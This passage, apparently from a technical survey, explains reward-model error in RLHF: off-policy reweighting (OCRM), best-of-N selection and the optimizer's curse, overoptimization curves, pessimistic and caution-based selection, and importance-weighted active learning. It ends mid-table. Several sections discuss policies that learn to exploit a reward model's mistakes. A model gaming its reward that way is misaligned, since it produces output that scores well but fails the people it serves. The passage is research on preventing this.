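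Reward models can stay accurate in practice. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. On 25,600 answers sampled during training and checked against an answer key, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a softmax judge built on the same model. The first judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. But correctness may be easier than human preference to judge on unfamiliar outputs.

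### Retraining on the same comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model as the policy changes, without collecting any new labels. Their argument for off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM) has four steps:

1. With unlimited comparisons of π0's outputs, ordinary training finds the reward model that fits those comparisons best.
2. After some policy updates, the reward model has to score outputs from π. The best reward model for this is the one with the lowest loss on pairs drawn from π.
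3. If no reward model in the family is exactly right, these two will generally differ, and the first will have a higher loss on π's pairs.
4. The policy updates then follow the wrong reward, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and computation.

A reward model can be accurate on outputs like its training data and inaccurate on others, just as a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can miss the rest. This argument shows that a gap in accuracy can exist, but not how large it is for a particular language model.

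To correct for the shift, OCRM multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y⁺) / π0(y⁺)] × [π(y⁻) / π0(y⁻)]

where y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. The prompt's probability and the rater's chance of preferring y⁺ cancel, because neither depends on the policy. In the running example, a comparison of B with C gets a weight of 11.2, and one of A with B gets 0.11. Comparisons of B with C make up 6% of the logged pairs with two different outputs, but 61% of the total weight.

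Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best fit for π's pairs as the log grows. Their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, so it's very loose for long texts. They also acknowledge that a better reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach the optimum.

The theory calls for a new reward model after every policy update, which would be too expensive. The practical version works in rounds:

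1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from π0.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled outputs, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that began the round.
3. Calculate each logged pair's weight under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
4. Reset PPO's optimizer and its value network, which predicts how much reward to expect, then return to step 2.

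OCRM therefore changes the penalty's reference to the latest policy each round, because the retrained reward model should be more accurate near that policy. Ordinary PPO keeps the policy near π0 throughout, because its reward model is most accurate there.

### Results with a gold reward

Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward, as the gold reward to avoid the cost of human labels. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries and later evaluated the trained policies. The table shows how often it scored their outputs above the dataset's reference answers. The researchers trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model with GRPO instead of PPO.

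| Task and model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
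| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Three rounds of OCRM beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every row. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-round OCRM. The other rows come from single runs, so the small gains on chat are uncertain.

On summaries, PPO and three rounds of OCRM both trained on 300,000 sampled outputs, so OCRM's advantage doesn't come from a longer run. Retraining the reward model raised the total time for Pythia 1B by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of Skywork-Reward as both labeller and judge, OCRM had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO.

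### How much the weights contribute

These results show that the whole procedure works, but the procedure changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on summaries with Pythia 1B, using one run each.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with optimizer and value network resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a changing KL reference | 67.5% |
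| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, which is most of the 9.0-point gain from two rounds of OCRM and about two-thirds of the 12.1-point gain from three. The 1.1-point difference from two rounds could easily be noise, given the variation between runs in the main experiment. The 4.2-point difference from three rounds is harder to dismiss as noise, but it also comes from comparing single runs.

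A changing reference also lets the policy move further from π0, so the researchers tried weaker KL penalties in ordinary PPO. This improved PPO's gold reward, but not to OCRM's level. The researchers note that the changing reference on its own is identical to the "reference resets" in ProRL, another training method from 2025.

The weights hardly differed from one another because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. A weight of e⁵⁰, for example, becomes e^0.05, or about 1.05. The main experiments also replaced the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90% π0 and 10% π, which limits the ratio to 10 and the final weight to about 1.002. Pairs that π is less likely than π0 to generate can lose more weight, but a log-ratio of −50 still gives a weight of about 0.95. A weight would fall to one half only at a log-ratio of about −693.

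Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this power roughly averages the ratios over tokens, since their chat answers have up to 106 tokens. But averaging over 106 tokens would require a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times as large as the one they use.

If the weights caused the improvement, raising them to a larger power might increase the win rate until noise became a problem. The researchers tried four powers without the mixture, again with one run each. The win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. They show no trend, even though a log-ratio of 50 becomes a factor of 4.5 at 0.03, so some pairs could count several times as much as others.

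Retraining the reward model more often gave worse final policies, even though it should help if the main problem is that the reward model lags behind the policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that PPO's value network is inaccurate for a while after each reset, which could hide any benefit from a more up-to-date reward model.

The experiments lack a run that changes the KL reference, resets the networks and retrains the reward model each round, but weights every pair equally. Retraining could help even without reweighting, because a second reward model trained on the same pairs may make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would stop being rewarded for them. Without an equal-weight run, repeated over several random seeds, the experiments can't show that the weights improved the language models.

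Stronger evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem in which each output is a pair of numbers. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the bumpy true reward, and the researchers used the full weights. Ordinary PPO stalled, while OCRM came close to the best policy in three rounds. Reweighting can therefore work when the reward model is badly misspecified and the outputs are simple, but the weights are much noisier for long texts.

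A later method improves training without changing the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an output from above average to below average, or the reverse. Outputs that need only a small change get less influence on the policy update. In tests on summaries and chat, judged by a gold reward model, this method had a higher win rate than a variant of GRPO and three other methods in most settings. Developers can also combine it with methods that change how the reward model is trained.

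## Choosing the output with the highest predicted reward

A developer can use a reward model without training the policy on it. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this needs no extra training and works with almost any language model, but can magnify a reward model's mistakes. An output can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger N makes both kinds more likely to appear.

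### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate:

1. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the option that is really best.
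2. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so it averages that option's true value. The highest estimate therefore averages at least the best true value.
3. The chosen option's true value can't exceed the best true value, and it falls short whenever the analyst picks a worse option.

The average gap between the winner's estimate and its true value is the *expected disappointment*. For three equally good options with normally distributed errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then change the choice less often. Because of a simulation error, the 2006 paper overstated how quickly the expected disappointment shrinks, so the table uses figures from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). The first two columns are in standard deviations of the error.

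| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 equal options, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

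### When every score is equally noisy

Suppose each output's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so with N = 16 the winner's score averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.5. For an output with score s, the expected true reward is

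s × Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(error)),

which is s/2 here. The winner's true reward therefore averages 1.25, half of what the reward model predicts.

Best-of-N still raises the winner's true reward, which averages 0.73 at N = 4, 1.25 at N = 16 and 2.29 at N = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula to show that noise of this kind can't by itself make true reward fall.

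Multiplying a score by that fraction is an example of *shrinkage*, which moves an estimate towards what the analyst expected before seeing the score. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to correct estimates in this way. When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage makes the prediction for the winner realistic but doesn't change which output wins.

### When some scores are noisier than others

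A reward model's errors tend to be larger on outputs unlike those people rated. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 95% of outputs that the labels cover well, and 3 on the 5% that they cover poorly. True rewards have the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | True reward when choosing by shrunken scores |
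|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 2.22 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| 32 | 2.80 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 64 | 3.49 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 7.10 | 0.71 | 3.16 |

True reward now peaks at around N = 30 and then falls, while the winner's predicted reward keeps rising. Poorly covered outputs make up about 8% of the winners at N = 4, a third at N = 32 and almost all of them at N = 1,000. At N = 1,000, about 50 of the candidates are poorly covered, and the one with the highest predicted reward usually ranks first because of a large prediction error.

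The reward model's average accuracy does not reveal this problem. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 9) = 0.70, which is lower than the 1.0 in the equal-noise example, where more samples always helped.

Shrinkage works well here because it reduces poorly covered scores much more than well-covered ones. It multiplies well-covered scores by 1/1.04 = 0.96 and poorly covered scores by 1/10, so a poorly covered output with a score of 7 ranks below a well-covered output with a score of 0.75.

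A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of this effect. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 gold coins. The labels on nine other boxes could be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of these is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so the box marked 60 is a worse choice than the box marked 50. Other readers objected that it's often unclear what prior to use. The example also depends on knowing how unreliable each label is.

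### Heavy-tailed errors

In the two-group example, true reward eventually rises again after its decline, reaching 0.96 at N = 10,000, because even a very noisy score contains some information. The outcome can be worse if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

With normal rewards and errors of equal variance, a total score of 10 most likely comes from a reward near 5 and an error near 5, because two fairly large values are more probable than one enormous value. With heavy-tailed errors, a high score more likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true reward of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the average without selection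 as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and true reward has no upper limit, the average instead rises without limit.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. If a policy produces outputs with a very high score t a fraction c/t of the time, its average score rises by about c. As t grows, this fraction shrinks, and if scores under π0 are heavy-tailed, the policy's KL divergence from π0 falls towards zero.

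Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the Starling 7B reward model's scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. These findings are only indirect evidence about the errors in the scores. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality, which the reassuring result for light tails requires.

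### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues gave the standard description of how true reward rises and falls, which they call *overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold reward, which stood in for true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized against the smaller models and measured the gold reward.

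They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, they calculated that divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed

- **Best-of-N:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

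Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

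*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward. A policy can therefore overoptimize without a separate reward model.

### An exact example with five outputs

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows how the curve depends on where the errors are, using an example with five outputs and two scorers. One scorer overrates two rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common output.

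| Output | Probability | True reward | Scorer that overrates rare outputs | Scorer that overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single sample has an average true reward of 0.31. With the scorer that overrates rare outputs, best-of-8 raises this average to 0.68 because it returns output c 55% of the time. At N = 64, it returns d 65% of the time and e 27% of the time, and the average falls to 0.35. At N = 1,000, it almost always returns e, and the average falls to 0.10.

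With the other scorer, true reward drops to 0.18 at N = 2 and keeps falling as N grows, so choosing a small N above 1 doesn't prevent the loss. But ratings of π0's outputs would soon reveal this scorer's mistake, since half of them would be of output a. The mistake about e matters only at large N, but it is harder to notice because only one rating in 200 would be of e.

### How the loss grows with N

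*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the worst case. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it is under π0, because an output with probability p appears among N samples with probability at most Np. A large N can therefore make a very rare mistake common.

In an earlier example, the reward model gave a score of 1 to a bad output that π0 writes once in 10,000 answers, and 0.5 to everything else. Best-of-100 returns the bad output about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

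More generally, let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on π0's outputs. If all the error falls on outputs with a total probability of 1/N, the error on each of them can be as large as e√N, and best-of-N will often pick one. Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases in which the loss is at least this large, apart from logarithmic factors. Their upper bound on the loss, relative to a better policy π*, is roughly

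C/N + e√N

for rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. C is the coverage measure from the analysis of χPO, and a larger C means worse coverage. The first term falls with N because more samples are more likely to include an output as good as π*'s. With C = 10 and e = 0.01, the two terms are equal at N = 100, where each is 0.1. The best guarantee that any method could offer is proportional to e√C, or about 0.03.

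### Pessimism when choosing an output

Huang and colleagues reach that better rate with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It applies χPO's chi-squared penalty when the model answers a prompt instead of during training:

1. Sample N outputs from π0 and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the samples equals 1. This quantity is each output's weight, and β sets the strength of the penalty.
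3. Go through a second set of samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If there isn't one, return another sample from π0.

Suppose four outputs have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β = 0.2. The cutoff is 0.4, which gives the outputs weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. If the second set has the same mix of outputs, the algorithm returns the top one three-quarters of the time and the next one a quarter of the time. With β = 0.05, only the top output has a positive weight.

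The weights limit how much more likely any output can become, however large N is. In the example with one bad output in 10,000, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of about 0.4 and a weight of 6 for the bad output. The algorithm returns it about 0.06% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-10,000. The same limit would apply to an equally rare output that really was excellent.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic algorithm on questions with right and wrong answers, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the policy. On GSM8K with a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.0% and 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tests weren't statistically significant. The comparison favours the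 pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers used the best β they had tried but kept N fixed at a very large value.

### Is best-of-N optimal after all?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the earlier analysis, which Block coauthored, used the wrong measure of success. Developers often evaluate a chatbot by its win rate against reference answers, and they also train reward models on comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two of π0's outputs in the wrong order.

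They prove that best-of-N, with a well-chosen N, has the best possible guarantee on win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. This result differs from the 2025 paper's because win rate limits how much a rare, exceptional output can count. An output better than 99% of π0's answers has a win rate of about 99% against them. Replacing it with one that has a hundred times the reward can raise the win rate by only one percentage point. The 2025 paper's examples of best-of-N doing badly relied on rare outputs with very high rewards.

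Which result applies depends on the use. If a company cares about how often users prefer its chatbot, win rate is a reasonable measure. If one answer in a thousand could cause serious harm, average reward is a better measure, because a disastrous answer lowers the win rate no more than one slightly worse than the answer it is compared with.

Win rate still falls when N is too large, so Sriraman and Block also propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of the N outputs, where the developer must choose M. With M = 32 and N = 3,200, the method picks one of the top 100. Increasing N further makes the estimate of the top 1/32 more precise but doesn't make the selection stronger. In the two-group example, this keeps true reward near 1.58 for any large N, compared with 0.71 for best-of-1,000.

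Soft best-of-N also selects less strongly, by giving higher-scoring outputs a higher probability instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with N = 75. No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the benefit modest.

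### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Another approach is to lower the scores of outputs that look unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block do this by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical outputs. Its predictions should be worse for unusual outputs, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each score. They call this *caution* because it reverses a technique that rewards a learner for exploring unfamiliar situations.

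They trained the second network on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K questions, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
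| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but ignoring the reward model worked best on the two harder ones.

Part of the benefit may come from lowering the rank of answers that lack the required format. The researchers describe a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000. It lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The method could also reject a correct solution because it is unfamiliar.

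The second network also learns from the policy's outputs, which aren't necessarily the outputs people rated. If the policy often writes something that no rater has seen, the network will still train on it, so the penalty will be small. In the four-output example, this would happen if a developer trained the network on outputs from a new policy that often produces D. The network would have to learn from the labelled outputs instead to detect missing labels.

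The larger versions of the second network predicted the features about twice as accurately as the smaller ones, but using them gave lower accuracy at large N (78.4–80.2%, compared with 81.3–82.2%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also predicted the features of unusual outputs well, which made those outputs harder to detect. When the second network instead predicted the features of a randomly initialized network, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

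### How many comparisons the choice of N needs

The methods so far take the reward model as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimize against a reward model trained on M comparisons. They find that the largest possible gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where K is the limit on KL divergence from π0. Beyond a certain point, a larger N or a weaker KL penalty is useless without more comparisons, and even many more comparisons help only slightly.

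Their model has a large set of possible responses, whose rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Nobody knows the rewards when choosing which pairs to compare. The limit due to M follows in three steps:

1. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons provide no information about a response that appears in none of them. Its expected reward is still μ after training, so choosing it adds nothing to the expected gain, even if the reward model gives it a very high score.
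2. All the expected gain therefore comes from compared responses. There are at most 2M of these, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt.
3. No policy can do better than choosing the best suitable response among them. For any t > 0, the expected gain from that choice is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The t that makes this smallest gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A similar argument gives K/t + tσ²/2 for a policy with KL divergence K, and hence a limit of σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies. With p = 0.01, the limit due to comparisons is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons less than double it.

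Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve gains of this order. In their proof, each response's score is its expected reward given the comparisons, which is a form of shrinkage. A response that was never compared gets a score of μ, so random error can't make it the highest-scoring response, as it can with an ordinary reward model.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its labels. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and trained the smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

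For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained nearly as much, 99.0%, and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger reward models with noise-free labels, √log M had a small but statistically significant advantage. The experiments are therefore good evidence that adding comparisons has sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

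They also don't test the first step of the proof. None of the responses to the new prompts had appeared in a comparison, so in the theoretical model the expected gain would have been zero. Gains occurred anyway because reward models generalize from one text to another, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough stand-in for this kind of generalization.

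They advise setting K near log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so N should be about 2.7pM, or about 8,000 when p = 0.01 and M = 300,000. A developer who doubles the number of comparisons should also double N.

That number is very uncertain because nobody can measure p directly. The proof that gains are achievable also covers increases in K only up to log(p√(2M)), or an N of about 20 in this example. The advice is therefore more useful for deciding how to change N as data accumulate than for choosing its initial value.

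### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | What the developer must know or choose |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage | How noisy each output's score is, and how much true rewards vary |
| Chi-squared pessimism | β, which depends on the reward model's average error and on coverage |
| Penalty for unfamiliar outputs | Which outputs are typical, and how much to subtract from the others |
| Smaller N, or a choice from the top 1/M | The N or M at which true reward peaks |
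| Several reward models | Whether their errors are independent |

Shrinkage gives the best average reward if its assumptions are correct, but it requires the most information. A simple penalty requires less, but its effect depends on its size. In the two-group example with N = 1,000, a poorly covered output still ranks first about 75% of the time after subtracting one standard deviation of the error from each score. Subtracting three standard deviations reduces this to less than 1%.

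Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, or penalize outputs on which the models disagree. If the models' errors were independent, averaging five models would reduce the standard deviation of the error on poorly covered outputs from 3 to 1.3, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 2.7. Models trained on the same comparisons lack labels for the same outputs, so their errors may well be correlated. Wahi likewise warns that a panel of evaluators can share a preference, such as one for long answers, that their agreement wouldn't reveal.

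Limiting N doesn't require an estimate of each output's error, but finding the right limit requires trusted ratings of the outputs that best-of-N selects. In the two-group example, true reward is 1.50 at N = 32 and 1.36 at N = 64. Even with perfectly accurate ratings, a developer would need to rate roughly 500 selected outputs at each value of N to detect that difference reliably.

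## Deciding which sampled outputs to label

Language models can generate outputs much faster than people can rate them, so developers often have to decide which outputs to send to raters. They could choose at random or use *active learning*, in which the learning system picks the items whose labels are likely to improve it most.

Choosing which points to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of points on a line, where every point below some unknown threshold is negative and every point above it is positive. Labelling the middle point rules out half of the possible thresholds, and the same step can be repeated on the half that remains. About 20 labels chosen this way locate the threshold as precisely as a million random ones.

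When an active learner chooses which items to label, the labeled items are no longer representative of the pool they came from. In a feedback log, selection therefore happens twice, first when π0 samples the outputs and again when the active learner chooses which of them get a rating.

### A group that never gets a label

A common form of active learning labels a few random points, fits a classifier, and then repeatedly labels the point closest to the classifier's current boundary. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) show how this can fail in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*. In their example, the data lie in four groups along a line, and the classifier has to predict positive for every point above some threshold.

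| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the negative half of group 3, for an error rate of 2.5%.

Most of the data are in groups 1 and 4, so a small random sample may come entirely from them. With ten initial labels, the chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The initial boundary then falls in group 3, and so does the point closest to it. Every later query also comes from group 3, and the learner settles on a threshold in the middle of that group. This threshold misclassifies all of group 2, for an error rate of 5%. Querying more labels this way doesn't help, because the learner confidently classifies group 2 as negative and never queries it. Random labelling would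 eventually find the better threshold.

Dasgupta describes a remedy in which the learner keeps track of every classifier that is still plausible instead of only the best one. After the same ten labels, any threshold between groups 1 and 4 is still plausible. These thresholds don't all classify group 2 the same way, so the learner requests labels there.

### Weighting the chosen labels

Weighting each label by the inverse of its output's chance of selection can correct the bias, provided that every output has a nonzero chance and the developer knows it. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 900 look routine and fail 2% of the time, and 100 look odd and fail 40% of the time. The true failure rate is (18 + 40) / 1,000 = 5.8%.

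A developer who labels 100 outputs of each kind will find about 2 failures among the routine ones and 40 among the odd ones. The raw failure rate is 42 out of 200, or 21%. But each routine output had a one-in-nine chance of being labeled, so it should count nine times. Every odd output was labeled, so each should count once. The corrected rate is (2 × 9 + 40 × 1) / 1,000 = 5.8%.

The corrected estimate is also more precise than one from a random sample of the same size. Its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 random labels, and a random sample would need about 280 labels to match it. Labelling odd outputs more often is therefore a good way to measure the failure rate, as long as the developer applies the weights.

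### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, combine weighting with the idea of tracking all plausible classifiers. In their method, items arrive one at a time, and the learner decides at random whether to request each label:

1. Keep every classifier whose weighted loss so far is within a margin Δ of the lowest. The losses run from 0 to 1.
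2. For a new item, consider each label it might have, and find the difference between the highest and lowest losses among the remaining classifiers. The largest such difference is the query probability, p.
3. Request the label with probability p, and give it a weight of 1/p.
4. Choose the classifier with the lowest weighted loss, and repeat.

For example, suppose the three remaining classifiers estimate the chance that an output is good at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the loss is the distance from the true label, their losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for a good output and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for a bad one. The largest difference is 0.4 in both cases, so the learner requests the label 40% of the time and gives it a weight of 2.5. If all three classifiers had estimated 0.9, the learner would not request the label.

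As with IPS, very small probabilities make the weighted average loss extremely noisy. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore prove their general guarantee for rules that keep p above some floor, p_min. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier's estimated loss after T items is within

(√2 / p_min) × √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss, where |H| is the number of possible classifiers. With a floor of 0.1, this guarantee could require up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary learning. That is a worst case, but it shows why a very low floor is risky.

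The query rule in step 2 doesn't need a floor. Because p is at least as large as the difference in loss between any two remaining classifiers, that difference divided by p never exceeds 1. Comparisons between classifiers therefore stay stable even when p is tiny. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never discards the best classifier, and the loss of the one it chooses is at most 2Δ higher, where

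Δ = √((8/t) × ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ))

and t is the number of items seen. This guarantee is loose. With 1,000 possible classifiers, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 items, 2Δ is still about 0.34.

This rule can find a good classifier without giving an accurate estimate of its loss. If all the remaining classifiers make the same mistake on some kind of output, p is zero and nobody labels those outputs. Labeling them wouldn't change which classifier looks best, but without those labels the estimated loss leaves out the shared mistakes. A developer who also wants to measure the failure rate still needs to keep p above some minimum for every output.

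In a test on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, the method performed about as well as a learner that saw all 2,000 labels, while requesting fewer than a third of them. The researchers used a smaller margin than the theorem requires. They also tested a simpler version that measures disagreement among ten decision trees and has a floor of 0.1. On five standard datasets, it used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Compared with learning from all the labels, its error rate was lower on two datasets and higher on three, mostly by less than a percentage point. The researchers didn't compare it with learning from an equally large random subset, so random selection may have achieved some of the same reduction in labels.

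Active learning also saves less when even the best classifier makes many mistakes. In the hard cases that Beygelzimer and colleagues construct, the fraction of labels it still needs, compared with random selection, is at least the best achievable error rate, ignoring constants. If raters disagree so often that the best possible predictor is wrong on about 25% of comparisons, active learning would still need roughly a quarter as many labels as random selection, a far smaller saving than the reduction from a million labels to 20 in Dasgupta's example.

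### Choosing from a fixed pool

Developers usually choose several outputs to label from a fixed pool, without labelling any output twice. Each choice removes an output from the pool and changes the probabilities for the next one. As a result, weighting each loss by 1/(Nq), where N is the size of the pool and q is the probability of that choice, no longer gives an unbiased average.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive two sets of weights that do. If the developer labels M outputs, and the mth choice had probability q_m, the weights are:

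- **PURE** (plain unbiased risk estimator): 1/(N q_m) + (M − m)/N
- **LURE** (levelled unbiased risk estimator): 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

In both cases, the estimate is the average of weight times loss over the labelled outputs. The table shows the weights when a developer labels three outputs from a pool of ten, either at random or with an active rule.

| Choice | Random: q | PURE | LURE | Active: q | PURE | LURE |
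|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
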